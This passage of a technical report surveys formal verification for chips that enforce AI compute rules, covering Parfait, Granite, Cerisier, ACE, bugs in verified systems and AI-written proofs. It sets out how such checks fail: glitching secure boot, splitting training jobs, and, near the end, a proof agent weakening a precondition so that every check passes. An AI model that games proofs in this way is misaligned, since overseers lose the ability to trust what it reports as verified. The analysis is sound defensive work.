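Knox's guarantee holds only if the emulator is not powerful enough to work out a secret key by brute force, and a person has to check this by reading the emulator's code. The specification must also be deterministic, which excludes devices with a true random number generator, although Zhao (2024), in an MIT thesis, extends the definition to them. Knox also could not handle the public-key signatures that a guarantee processor would need to report to outsiders, because the calculations were too complicated for its solver.

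### Parfait: adding layers to reach larger devices

In *Modular Verification of Secure and Leakage-Free Systems*, Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues solve the signature problem with Parfait, which divides the proof into steps. They prove in Rocq that information-preserving refinement can be chained, so if the circuit leaks no more than the assembly code, and the assembly code leaks no more than the specification, then the circuit leaks no more than the specification.

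Parfait's five levels are the specification, a program in a C-like language designed for proof, C, assembly and the circuit. The developer proves the first step, reusing an existing library of proved cryptographic code, and CompCert handles the step from C to assembly. For the last step, a tool runs the assembly code and the circuit side by side with unknowns in place of secret data. At intervals it uses an SMT solver to check that their registers and memory agree. One signature takes tens of millions of clock cycles, and without these comparisons the formulas would become too complicated for the solver.

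The table lists each device's size in lines of code and the time a computer took to check the hardware proof. The specifications leave out the definitions of standard cryptographic algorithms.

| Device | Framework | Specification | Software | Circuit | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIN-protected backup | Knox | 32 | 190 | 2,670 | 3.6 hours |
| Password hasher | Knox | 5 | 240 | 3,020 | 1.3 hours |
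| One-time code generator | Knox | 10 | 360 | 2,950 | 52 minutes |
| Password hasher | Parfait | 30 | 1,000 | 13,500 | 6 minutes |
| Certificate signer | Parfait | 40 | 2,300 | 13,500 | 80 hours |

The two frameworks ran on different computers, so their times are only roughly comparable. The Knox times also leave out sudden power loss, and including it raised the time for the PIN device to about 16 hours.

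The developers built the certificate signer together with Parfait itself and do not report separately how much work it took. Writing and proving the password hasher then took two hours. Moving the devices to a different processor took another two hours and ten new lines of proof. These low figures depend on a fixed design in which the device repeatedly reads a command, computes, saves its state and replies.

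A policy engine would fit this design, with the rules as the stored state, a request as the command, and "allow" or "deny" as the reply. But Parfait requires the computing time to depend only on the command, and an engine normally takes longer when it has more rules. The designers could make every decision take as long as the slowest one. Or, if the rules are public, they could add to the specification an operation that reveals them, as Knox permits for information that doesn't need to stay secret.

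Parfait's proof covers one program on one processor. Someone has to rerun the 80-hour check after each firmware update, which would fit easily into a three-month update cycle. The check covers the machine code itself, so nobody has to trust the GCC compiler, which builds the rest of the firmware. But the signer is slow, producing 1.1 signatures a second, compared with 8.1 for the same code compiled with GCC and 12 to 14 for two commercial devices. One signature a second would probably be enough for a device that approves training jobs.

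The links between the levels are weaker than the proofs. Each part of the proof uses a different tool, and Athalye and colleagues connect the parts with an argument on paper. For example, they assume that the compiler that produces the C code and CompCert, which compiles it, give that code the same meaning. The compiler that produces the C code has only a partial proof, also on paper. The trusted computing base also includes the solver and the tool that converts the circuit into formulas. Like Knox, Parfait doesn't cover physical attacks, including measurements of a device's power use.

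### Granite: one proof for many programs

*Granite*, from July 2026, takes the opposite approach to Parfait. Lau and her co-authors verified a processor once, for every program that follows certain rules about secrets. The processor works on several instructions at a time and uses speculative execution, which attacks like Spectre exploit.

The proof relies on a contract that lists what may affect timing: the addresses a program reads and writes, the branches it takes and certain facts about the inputs to slow instructions. Let $L(P,s)$ be the record of these events when program $P$ runs with secret $s$, and let $T(P,s)$ be what an observer sees on the processor's wires at each clock cycle. Leaving out interrupts and outside input, the theorem is

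$$\big(\forall s_1,s_2:\ L(P,s_1)=L(P,s_2)\big)\ \Rightarrow\ \big(\forall s_1,s_2:\ T(P,s_1)=T(P,s_2)\big).$$

If the secret does not affect the listed events, it does not affect the timing either. The door-opener program's table lookups depend on the key, so it would fail the condition on the left and the theorem would not apply to it.

Interrupts make the problem harder. A specification usually leaves open when the processor responds to one, and an ordinary correctness proof allows any response time the specification permits. A processor could then respond at once when a secret bit is 1 and later when it is 0, and still meet its specification. Lau and colleagues therefore require that the response time depend only on public information.

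They combined the theorem with a program that checks machine code for compliance, which took about two days to write and prove. The checker accepted a version of the Salsa20 cipher in under a second, and the result is a single Rocq theorem about that code on that circuit. Relying on this theorem doesn't require trusting the contract or the compiler, but it does require trusting other parts, including Rocq's kernel, a model of memory and a 200-line program that prints the circuit in a standard hardware language. The processor supports only a small selection of RISC-V instructions, and the team has not yet tested it as part of a complete chip.

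### OpenTitan and Caliptra

A chip's root of trust is the part that starts first and verifies everything else. OpenTitan and Caliptra are open root-of-trust designs, so a government could inspect them in a way that it cannot inspect NVIDIA's.

Parfait's larger devices use Ibex, the processor from OpenTitan. Athalye and colleagues removed one kind of reset from it, replaced its multiplier and surrounded it with 500 lines of their own circuitry, so their proofs don't cover the exact processor in OpenTitan or the rest of that chip. Other researchers have used LeaVe to check variants of Ibex for timing leaks. But as Lau and colleagues note, LeaVe assumes the processor computes correct results, and tools of this kind typically assume no interrupts occur.

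None of these results covers Caliptra. An open design lets outsiders write and rerun proofs, but anyone choosing between the two would still need to know which properties have been proved for which blocks.

### Cerisier: trusting a result that passed through hostile code

States that distrust one another would want evidence that a chip is running the approved engine, which attestation provides. A device computes a hash of a program and certifies that a message came from the program with that hash. The message may pass through software that the chip's owner controls, so a proof has to cover the trusted program, the checker and arbitrary code between them.

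Rousseau, Carnier and colleagues (2026), in *Cerisier*, present the first logic for such proofs. In their simplest example, a client wants the result of a calculation, which should be 42. Untrusted code starts a protected program, called an enclave, to do the calculation and then passes the result back. The argument goes as follows:

1. The developer proves that the enclave only ever vouches for the value 42.
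2. A general theorem covers all untrusted code. Whatever that code does, it cannot produce a message that passes the check for this enclave unless the message has the property proved in step 1.
3. The client checks the message and stops if the check fails. If it continues, the value must be 42.

For a guarantee processor, the property might be that the enclave attests only to decisions that follow from the approved rules. The owner's software could withhold such a decision but not forge one.

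The general theorem holds because the modeled processor enforces capabilities in hardware, whereas seL4 enforces them in software. Rousseau and colleagues checked the logic and three examples in Rocq, using a mathematical model of a processor. Their theorem covers attestation between programs on the same machine. A foreign inspector would also need a signature from a key inside the chip and a proof that the real circuit behaves like the model.

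### ACE: a partly proved monitor

*ACE* (Ozga, Hunt and colleagues, 2025) describes a security monitor for small RISC-V systems. The monitor isolates protected virtual machines from one another and from the hypervisor, the software that normally manages them. A guarantee processor could use such a monitor to isolate its policy engine from its network code.

ACE is written in Rust, and only about 240 of its 8,000 lines are "unsafe" code, in which the compiler cannot rule out memory errors. Its developers use RefinedRust to prove in Rocq that such code is memory-safe. So far they have proved this for a core part of the monitor. The proofs of the rest, and of the isolation itself, are still in progress.

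The core part includes a system of page tokens. When the monitor starts, it creates one token for each page of protected memory, and holding a token means owning its page. Rust does not allow a program to use the same token twice, so two virtual machines cannot receive the same page. The proof has to show that a token gives exclusive control of its page and that reads through the token never go outside the page.

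The compiler also helps against a hostile hypervisor. When the hypervisor requests a new protected machine, it supplies the addresses of the pages to copy. One of those addresses could point into another machine's protected memory, and a monitor that didn't check the address would copy that machine's secrets into the new one. ACE uses different data types for protected and unprotected addresses and checks every address it receives, so code that skipped the check would not compile.

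Ozga and colleagues assume that the hardware is correct and that nobody attacks it physically. They ran ACE on a commercial RISC-V board, where protected machines did most computing work at nearly full speed but handled about half as much network traffic. The board lacked the unit that ACE needs to keep other devices out of protected memory. It also had no root of trust, so the team tested attestation with a hard-coded key.

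## What the proofs leave trusted

Every proof so far depends on a specification, and no tool can confirm that a specification matches what people intended. The systems differ in what else their users must trust.

| System | Property proved | Artefact covered | Software still trusted | Assumptions about hardware and surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Forbid overrides permit, default deny, sound type-checking | Lean model; only tests link it to the Rust engine | Lean's kernel, the Rust engine and its compiler | Requests and stored data are true and complete |
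| AWS engine | Functional correctness | Dafny program | Dafny's verifier and solver, the translation to Java, Java's runtime and libraries | Each service passes on the right request and policies |
| SymCert | Sound and complete analysis of rules | Lean analyser; only tests link it to the Rust port | Lean's kernel, the SMT solver, the code connecting them | No records are missing from the stored data |
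| Jitterbug | Machine code for each instruction matches the bytecode | A version of each compiler in a language Jitterbug can analyse | The SMT solver, the translation to or from C, Linux's safety checker | The processor matches its model |
| CompCert | Assembly code does only what the C source allows | Compiler written in Rocq | Rocq, the OCaml compiler, parts of parsing, the assembler and linker | The source has no undefined behaviour; memory never runs out |
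| seL4 on 32-bit Arm | Functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality | C code and binary | Isabelle, HOL4, solvers, some assembly and boot code | Caches, devices and processor behave as modelled |
| NVIDIA firmware | Absence of run-time errors; functional properties in some cases | Selected SPARK modules | SPARK's tools, the compiler, any C code the modules call | The processor works correctly |
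| Lightbulb | Inputs and outputs always meet the specification | Program and processor design together | Rocq | The finished chip matches the design |
| Parfait signer | Right answers, and no leak through the output wires | Machine code and circuit design | Rocq, an SMT solver, a paper argument joining the proofs | Nobody tampers with the chip or measures its power use |

People call all of these systems verified, and Lean's website describes AWS as formally verifying Cedar, but the proofs rule out different mistakes. If an engine ignored the last rule in every policy, a proof like the one for the AWS engine would fail, because the specification makes every rule count. Cedar's proofs would still succeed if the mistake were only in the Rust code, so the tests would have to catch it. A proof that rules out run-time errors would also succeed, because skipping a rule doesn't crash the engine.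 CompCert would carry the mistake into the compiled code, and seL4 would keep other programs from interfering with the engine but wouldn't detect the mistake.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues looked for bugs in three research prototypes that keep copies of the same data on several servers (*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, 2017). IronFleet and Verdi aim to make the copies behave like a single server. Chapar gives a weaker guarantee, that nobody sees an effect before its cause. The team read the code and specifications, and tested the systems with a tool that duplicated and reordered network packets and cut disk writes short. Whenever they found a bug in one system, they checked the others for it.

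"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reported 16 bugs. None was in the protocols that keep copies of the data consistent, although the team spent more than eight months looking for such errors. Eleven were in the shim layer, the unproved code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools and two in the specifications.

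The shim bugs came from wrong assumptions at an interface. Verdi used line breaks to separate commands but did not remove them from the text that users sent, so a user could insert extra commands into one request. When a restarted Verdi server could not open its saved state, perhaps because too many files were open, it ran as if no saved state existed and answered as if the earlier operations had never happened. A guarantee processor that stores a running total of computation could have the same bug and restart the total from zero.

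One crash happened inside code generated from a proved program. A function that called itself once per missing entry ran out of stack memory when another server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof did not cover memory use, and neither does CompCert's.

The specification bugs did not make the servers misbehave, but they would have let faulty versions pass verification. As noted earlier, IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request exactly once. The team needed to change only seven lines to exploit this gap. IronFleet's developers had known about it and did not consider it a bug, because they defined the guarantee differently. In Chapar, a test inside an "if" statement repeated that statement's condition, so it could never fail.

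The worst tool bug was in IronFleet's build program, which read Dafny's report only as far as the line that counts errors. Dafny reported solver crashes on a later line, so the build program missed them. The solver crashed because the package combined a 64-bit solver with 32-bit libraries, and the build program then accepted every program, even one that asserted "false".

For comparison, the team sampled a year of bug reports from four mature systems without proofs and found 12 protocol bugs. Those systems are much larger and have far more users, so the numbers do not measure how much the proofs helped. A plausible reason for the difference is that an error in proved code survives only if the specification or the tools contain a second error that hides it, whereas one mistake in the shim layer is enough to cause a failure. The team found no shim bugs in IronFleet, which had the least unproved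 code. Three prototypes are a small sample, and the study looked mainly at source code, so it may undercount faults in compilers and operating systems.

### Errors inside specifications and proofs

Newer evidence comes from cryptographic libraries, which a guarantee processor would need to check signatures. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two libraries whose developers advertise formal verification. Nine were in unproved code, including a byte-order error that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal.

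The other four were in the specifications and proofs. Three involved ML-KEM, a standard method of agreeing on keys: a wrong constant, a missing mathematical step, and a false proof about how data turn into bytes. The fourth involved ML-DSA, a signature standard, where a wrong description of multiplication undermined the proofs about a fast version for Intel processors.

In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, libcrux developer Bhargavan (2026) wrote in February that nobody had yet found a bug in the library's verified code, a statement that Kobeissi's June revision contradicts. He also reports that in nine years, the developers of HACL*, an older library that Firefox and Linux use, twice found errors in its specifications. More often, users found bugs in the 1,800 lines of unproved C that accompany its 135,000 lines of generated code.

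A wrong specification is harder to correct than an ordinary bug because fixing only the code breaks the proof that the code matches the specification. AWS caught its specification errors by comparing its new engine with the old one, but an engine with no predecessor can't be checked this way.

An incomplete specification leaves room for a backdoor. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) gives the example of a program that checks solvers' certificates that a formula has no solution. Its theorem guarantees that whenever the program accepts a certificate, the formula has no solution. The theorem would still hold for a version that rejects valid certificates after a secret signal, or one that copies its input to an extra output. In a policy engine, functional correctness would rule out the wrong rejections because it fixes every answer. It would not rule out the extra output unless the specification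 also lists everything the engine may send.

The verified code may also differ from the code programmers wrote. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) found that hax, the tool libcrux uses to translate Rust into a language for proofs, can change a program's meaning.

### False proofs that passed the checkers

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust. According to the Lean developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the proof exploited two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel failed to check one argument in a certain kind of nested definition. Nanoda checked that argument, but elsewhere it failed to check the name of a type, and it accepted an expression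 that the proof put there.

The developers posted a fix an hour after receiving the report. But according to release notes from Lean (2026), the bug got past even the procedure that the manual recommends for checking potentially malicious proofs. The August notes list a second such bug, which an up-to-date outside checker would have stopped. Carneiro's checker, Lean4Lean, shared the Collatz bug because it had copied that part of Lean's kernel. A government that wants an independent check therefore needs a checker whose code was written separately.

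Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) showed that a flaw in a text function outside the kernel could let a nonsense proof display Lean's check marks. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants too. Carneiro explains that ordinary tests tend to miss these bugs because the bugs usually lie in cases the developer never thought about.

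SMT solvers have similar faults. Philipp's team asked z3 for a set of numbers from 0 to 3 that contains 0 and has four members when combined with itself. In its default configuration, z3 reported that no such set exists, although {0, 1, 2, 3} is one. A widely used certificate checker, drat-trim, read −010 as −8 because it treated the leading zero as octal notation, and then accepted a one-line "proof" that a solvable formula had no solution. Another solver, Sundance, ignored commands that withdraw part of a question, so it produced a valid proof about the wrong question. A checker can catch this error only if it reads the original question itself.

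Donaldson has spent years testing verification tools and is still not fully convinced that their bugs pose much danger (*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, 2026). That doubt seems reasonable when developers are honest, but less so when a proof's author wants a false proof to pass, or when an AI agent gets a reward whenever one does. Kumar's proof shows that someone can target two checkers at once. Using more checkers makes such an attack harder, and a public comparison by Lean included more than a dozen in November 2026.

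Philipp's team also attacked their own system, in which AI agents write checkers that are proved correct. The checkers rejected every false certificate, but the team found six gaps in the surrounding code and procedures. One modified program let an outside setting replace the verdict, so it printed "verified" for a certificate that the proved code had rejected. A policy engine's decision also passes through a final piece of code before reaching the accelerator, and an error there could turn a deny into an allow.

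### Hardware that departs from its model

A proof about software uses a model of the processor that defines which state follows each instruction. If the real processor reaches a different state, the theorem doesn't apply. This can happen because the model is wrong, as with CompCert's lists of overwritten registers, or because the circuit contains a design error. Proofs like the one for the lightbulb remove both risks, but a manufacturing defect or a worn-out transistor can still change a result.

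Hardware companies use commercial equivalence checkers to confirm that a circuit matches its description in a programming language. Donaldson's group tested such tools with designs they knew to be equivalent to very simple circuits. Several tools gave wrong answers, and in some cases the group could get a tool to "prove" that a design computes a value it does not. The manufacturers have since fixed these bugs.

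An attacker who holds the chip can also cause a fault on purpose. Petrie and Aarne warn that secure boot, which runs only firmware with a valid signature, does not fully resist physical attacks. A simplified boot program might look like this:

```
        r0 = verify(firmware, signature)   ; 1 if valid
        if r0 != 1 goto reject
        start firmware
reject: stop
```

The attacker loads unsigned firmware and briefly lowers the supply voltage just as the processor reaches the second line. If the processor skips that instruction, it starts the firmware even though `verify` returned 0. The attacker can restart the chip and retry with slightly different timing until this works. A proof that `verify` is correct remains valid because it assumes the processor carries out every instruction.

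A common defence is to test the result twice, so that skipping one instruction is not enough to bypass the check. But a compiler that has been proved correct may remove the second test. In CompCert's model, `r0` cannot change between the tests, so deleting the second one leaves the program's behaviour the same. Someone has to check that the second test is still in the machine code.

A proof can include some faults. Let $\text{run}_k(Q,x)$ be a run of machine code $Q$ on firmware $x$ in which the processor skips the $k$-th instruction. The requirement is then

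$$\forall\, x, k:\quad x \text{ has no valid signature} \ \Rightarrow\ \text{run}_k(Q,x) \text{ does not start } x.$$

The program above fails when the processor skips the second line. A safer version would set `r0` to 0 before the call and test it twice afterwards, and the code inside `verify` would need similar protection. Even then, the theorem would cover one skipped instruction, but not two or a laser pulse that changes a register.

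Side channels can reveal a computation's secrets without changing the computation. A proof of functional correctness doesn't rule them out, because it relates inputs to outputs and doesn't cover physical effects such as the chip's power use. A processor's power use depends slightly on how many bits change at each step, so someone who records it over thousands of signatures can average out the noise and recover the key. Even Parfait's proof leaves out power use, and Bhargavan says that libcrux has no proof against any kind of side channel for the compiled program.

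### False inputs and stolen keys

A correct engine gives wrong decisions when its inputs are false, as with the counter that reported a tenth of the true figure. Petrie and Aarne warn that if a guarantee processor sits on a separate card and reads the accelerator's memory through the server, a sophisticated owner might intercept those reads and supply false data. Putting the processor on the main chip, or directly in the path of the accelerator's data, would make this harder.

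An owner could also evade the example rule even if the counter reports every job correctly, by splitting a training run of $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations into four jobs of $7.5 \times 10^{25}$ and labeling them as four different models. Each job would be below the rule's limit. To catch the owner, the system would need evidence that the jobs train the same model, which the rule does not require.

The proofs also don't cover misuse of the signing keys. A valid signature shows that someone used the private key, but not who used it or whether they had permission. A thief with the keys used to approve rule updates could install a policy that permits everything, and the verified engine would apply it. Officials who hold the keys legitimately could be pressured into doing the same. If several parties must sign, a thief needs several keys, but this doesn't protect against signers who agree to break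 the rules or who misread an update.

The key inside the chip needs different protection, because an owner who extracts it can use an ordinary computer to sign reports that appear to come from a compliant chip. Petrie and Aarne therefore want the chip to store its secrets so that scanning equipment cannot read them.

### Whether a proof can be about a machine

People disputed the worth of such proofs before any of these systems existed. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that program proofs would never play the role that proofs have in mathematics. Mathematicians come to trust a theorem because others read the proof, simplify it and use it in their own work. Nobody would do that with thousands of dull lines about one program, which would soon change anyway. An earlier version of the paper opens with the logician J. Barkley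 Rosser asking how anyone could show that a precise definition matches a vague intuition, a question that also applies to a policy engine's specification.

The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that logic can establish facts about an algorithm, which is an abstract object, but only observation can show how a running program behaves, because it is a physical process. On this view, no proof can guarantee what a chip will do.

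Defenders of verification can accept Fetzer's distinction and reply that a proof leaves fewer things to doubt, and that people can inspect them. Bhargavan makes this case for HACL*, whose reviewers can concentrate on the unproved code and the specifications. Machine checking also partly answers De Millo and colleagues, because many people can examine one small proof checker instead of every proof. In *A Polemical Overreach* (2019), Lipton recalls an anthology editor passing on a colleague's complaint that the 1977 paper by De Millo and colleagues overreached. The editor also pointed out that verification is now common in hardware design.

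The bugs found in verified software support the reply for code that was proved against a sound specification. Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol errors, and Csmith found no errors in CompCert's optimisation passes. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of 105 million runs in which the more serious bug was in Lean's runtime. The runtime added 24 to a requested memory size without checking for overflow, so a request for nearly $2^{64}$ bytes produced a buffer of about 23 bytes. A reviewer who knew that the proofs assumed a correct runtime could have checked the runtime first.

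The record gives less support to the idea that people will inspect those places. The errors in libcrux's specifications were in public files, and IronFleet's users could have read its build program. The list of places can also be incomplete, as when the Axon compiler's proof did not account for a register that Apple reserves. Publicity did help with Lean, where outsiders found the kernel bugs, others reduced them to short examples, and the developers fixed them within days. This resembles the social process that De Millo and colleagues thought program proofs would lack, except that people applied it to the checker rather than to the proofs.

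Fetzer's objection is stronger for AI chips than for cloud software. AWS controls the machines that run its engine and has no reason to attack them, but the owner of a guarantee processor may have both the motive and the equipment to push it outside the conditions its proofs assume. Physical tests would have to show whether the enclosure can prevent that.

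## What proofs cost to write and to keep up to date

Cedar's developers proved their type-checker sound in 18 person-days, while the proof of seL4 took about 20 person-years. Anyone budgeting for a proved policy engine needs to know why the two differ so much, and how much of the proof work must be redone each time the rules or the engine change.

| Project | Lines of code proved | Lines of proof | Proof lines per line of code | Time |
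|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jitterbug's 32-bit RISC-V compiler | 1,964 (C) | 336, all specification | 0.2 | Ten months |
| Cedar model | 1,673 (Lean) | 5,033 | 3 | 18 person-days for the type-checker proof |
| AWS engine | 2,751 (Dafny) | 11,570, including specification | 4 | Four years |
| Jitk | 520 (Rocq) | 2,300 | 4 | – |
| CompCert in 2009 | About 5,900 (Rocq) | About 31,900 | 5 | 3 person-years |
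| SymCert | 2,239 (Lean) | 21,747 | 10 | 83 person-days |
| seL4 in 2009 | 8,700 (C) | 200,000 | 23 | 20 person-years |

These ratios are only loosely comparable. Cedar's is low partly because it counts the model and leaves out 15,693 lines of unverified Rust. Jitterbug's developers wrote almost no proof because they used an SMT solver, whereas seL4's team wrote theirs in Isabelle. A longer proof can also be better. The AWS team made some proofs nearly four times as long to stop them breaking.

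Authors also count lines differently. Chakarov and colleagues report a 5 to 1 ratio of proof to code for the AWS engine, which fits their figures only if the 1,557 lines of assumptions about Java's libraries count as proof. For CompCert, Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives 8 to 1, but Leroy's 2009 breakdown gives between 5 and 6 to 1.

Person-time is a better measure where figures exist. At 220 working days a year, SymCert took about 37 person-days per thousand lines of code and CompCert about 110. seL4 took about 280, not counting the 9 person-years its team spent on reusable tools. A thousand-line evaluator for a guarantee processor might therefore take one person from two months to more than a year. This estimate is rough because SymCert's developer could build on an existing model of Cedar, while seL4's team started with very little.

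Proofs may also be a small part of a project's effort. Chakarov and colleagues say a third of their effort went to specification, implementation and proof together, a third to compilation, and a third to testing, so proof alone took less than a third. In SymCert, by contrast, proofs took 505 of the 663 hours.

### New rules, new features and new engines

Changing the rules takes the least work, because the engine's proof already covers every policy. If the parties halve the limit in the example rule from $10^{11}$ units to $5 \times 10^{10}$, an analyst only has to run two searches on the rules. The first looks for a job that the new rule allows and the old one denies. It finds none, so the update grants no new permission. The second looks for a job that only the old rule allows, and returns a case such as $n = 7 \times 10^{10}$ outside the treaty region on firmware 7, which is the kind of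 job the update is meant to block.

Such searches take a fraction of a second, and Torlak reports that AWS runs Zelkova a billion times a day. Most of the effort is the time people spend deciding which questions to ask and reading the answers.

A new language feature costs more, because it changes the specification. If the parties want a permission to expire on a certain date, for instance, the language needs dates. Torlak compares the work of adding three features to Cedar's Lean model and then to SymCert:

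| Feature | Lines added to the model | Time | Lines added to SymCert | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enumerated entity types (a fixed list of allowed entities) | 107 | 3 days | 22 | Minutes |
| Dates and times | 950 | 26 days | 2,537 | 8 days |
| Entity tags (labels attached to entities) | 367 | 1 day | 1,261 | 4 days |

Adding enumerated types to SymCert took almost no work because it already handled actions, which are also a fixed list. Tags changed how stored data are represented and affected every SymCert component except the authorizer, but the developers could reuse most of the new lemmas from one component in the next.

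Support for dates and times added 15 functions. A developer new to Lean wrote the SymCert part in 8 days, although it was more than twice as long as the change to the model. Work on the model was slowed by an ambiguous proposal. A similar ambiguity in a chip's rule language would probably take even longer to settle, because several governments would have to agree on what the proposal meant.

The three features took about 42 person-days in total, which one person could fit into a three-month update cycle. But these figures leave out work on the Rust engine and the Rust port of SymCert, which have no proofs to extend. If the engine on a chip had a proof of its running code, every new feature would require work on that proof too.

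The work of updating a proof varies most when the engine or processor changes. If only the engine changes, its developers can prove the new version against the old specification, and Chakarov and colleagues say they have already changed the AWS engine quickly this way. A new processor can require years of work, as with seL4, which still has no integrity or confidentiality proof for 64-bit x86. But moving Parfait's devices to another processor took two hours of human work, because a tool redid most of the proof.

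More of this work is becoming automatic. *Automatic Checking of Compiler Correctness with E-Graphs* (Chlipala, 2026) describes a tool that can prove the correctness of a compiler for a language it has never seen, without human hints. The tool relies on e-graphs, data structures that store many equivalent forms of an expression. Such a tool could make it much easier to change the bytecode in which a chip receives its rules.

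Automatic checks can also run whenever the code changes. *Kani* (Zech, 2026) presents a tool that tries to prove properties of Rust programs, such as the absence of crashes. In a campaign to verify Rust's standard library, the tool rechecks more than 16,000 small proof tasks after each change, so a developer learns at once which change broke a proof.

### Proofs written by AI

Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that an early version of the coding agent Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps but needed an expert to manage the project. In December 2025, Kleppmann's *Prediction* argued that AI would make verification cheap enough for ordinary software. By late 2026, AI agents were writing proofs far larger than any that people had written by hand.

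In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to see if any of them make it fail. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the scope. For each of 239 test programs $P$, Claude proved that

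$$\forall x:\quad \text{size}(x) < 64\ \text{MB} \ \Rightarrow\ P \text{ exits normally on } x,$$

meaning without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmer wrote into the test). The theorems are about compiled RISC-V code that runs as a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory and a model of Linux around it. Rocq's kernel checked the proofs, and the work took a few weeks.

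This is mostly the weakest of the properties that people call "verified", since a policy engine could pass and still give wrong answers. But the assertions could make the result much stronger. A test program could run an engine and its specification on the same input, as Cedar's differential tests do, and assert that the answers match. A proof that the assertion never fails would then establish functional correctness for every input up to the size limit.

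Claude's proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. It adds that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. In those cases the theorem covers the repaired code and guarantees nothing about the old version. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, follows the published standard, and that kind of proof is closer to what a policy engine needs.

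RISC-V made the task easier. Most people run these libraries on x86 or Arm processors with glibc, the usual C library on Linux, and Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, shows how much harder verification is there. One routine for comparing two pieces of text has 14 instructions in the simpler RISC-V library but 316 in the version that glibc selects for the team's x86 processor. People and AI models together took about six weeks to produce a Lean proof that covers an x86 program's run from start to exit. The theorem assumes one processor model and does not rule out a crash during start-up, before the program's main code begins. The designers of a guarantee processor could avoid most of these difficulties by choosing a simple RISC-V core and a small library.

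*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's agents proved deeper properties of the Arm machine code of libsignal, the software that encrypts Signal messages. One is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys still can't read earlier messages. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines of Lean and depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to trust. A guarantee processor's signed reports would need proofs of this kind, because the reports depend on cryptography as well as on the engine.

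AI agents have also written models of existing code. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had an agent translate functions from the standard Python interpreter into Lean line by line. The agent tested each translation against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before proving anything about it, and a second agent then reviewed the work. The project has produced 613,318 lines of Lean and 418 bug reports, and its accepted work covers 16 percent of the interpreter. As with Cedar, the model has been tested against the program people run but not proved to match it.

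A firewall is the closest case to a policy engine. Linux's nftables system compiles rules about network traffic into bytecode that the kernel runs. In 2026 the research organisation Basis used language models and Rocq on that compiler and found two serious bugs. A proof of the compiler alone would not cover the kernel code that runs the bytecode, or show that the administrator wrote the right rules.

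A proof about machine code applies to one compiled file, so whoever maintains it has to redo at least part of it after every change to the source or the compiler. Doing that by hand four times a year would be impractical. If agents can handle 239 programs in a few weeks, redoing the proof of one small engine for each firmware release looks feasible, and a broken proof need not delay a security fix for long.

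### What people still have to read

Kleppmann argues that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the proof checker will reject it and the model can try again. This is right about ordinary mistakes, but the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture shows that a bug in the checker can let a false proof through. Such bugs are rare, and developers can fix them. A wrong specification is a more lasting problem, because a checker accepts a correct proof of the wrong statement.

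Mathematicians can sometimes check a theorem's formal statement automatically by comparing it with one already agreed on. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how a team of Claude agents proved the theorem in Lean in under two weeks, and how a program confirmed that what they proved matched the statement in Lean's mathematics library. A new policy language has no agreed statement to compare with, so someone has to write one and the parties have to read it.

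Weak specifications can look convincing. A hypothetical SPARK procedure, `Add_Job`, adds a job to the running total if it fits under the limit, and its precondition is `Total <= Limit`. An agent that struggled with the proof could change the precondition to `Total = 0`. Every check would still succeed, but the theorem would now cover only the first job. If the precondition were `Total < 0`, no value of `Total` could meet it, and the tools would accept any procedure. An agent rewarded for each finished proof has an incentive to make changes like these.

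A specification that an AI writes by reading the code can repeat the code's bugs. If the code treats `>=` as `>`, the specification may do so too, and the proof will then succeed despite the bug.

Projects have so far dealt with this by keeping people involved in writing the specification. Chaudhuri and colleagues used a human-guided agent to write their specification and accepted a proof only if its statement matched the approved version, so the agents writing proofs could not weaken it. Crichton (2026), in *Proof-Oriented Programming in Verus vs. Lean*, wrote the specifications for a small data structure, a set of numbers, largely by hand and left most of the proofs to AI. The correct specification for a treaty's rules on AI chips is less obvious than the one for a set of numbers.

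Even careful people miss things when they verify a system. In October 2025 Succinct Labs announced that it was working with another company to verify all the core RISC-V circuits of SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. Gunton, on an Ethereum Foundation website, found that the finished work proved strong properties of certain parts of the system. Reviewers later discovered gaps that nobody had known about when the results came out.

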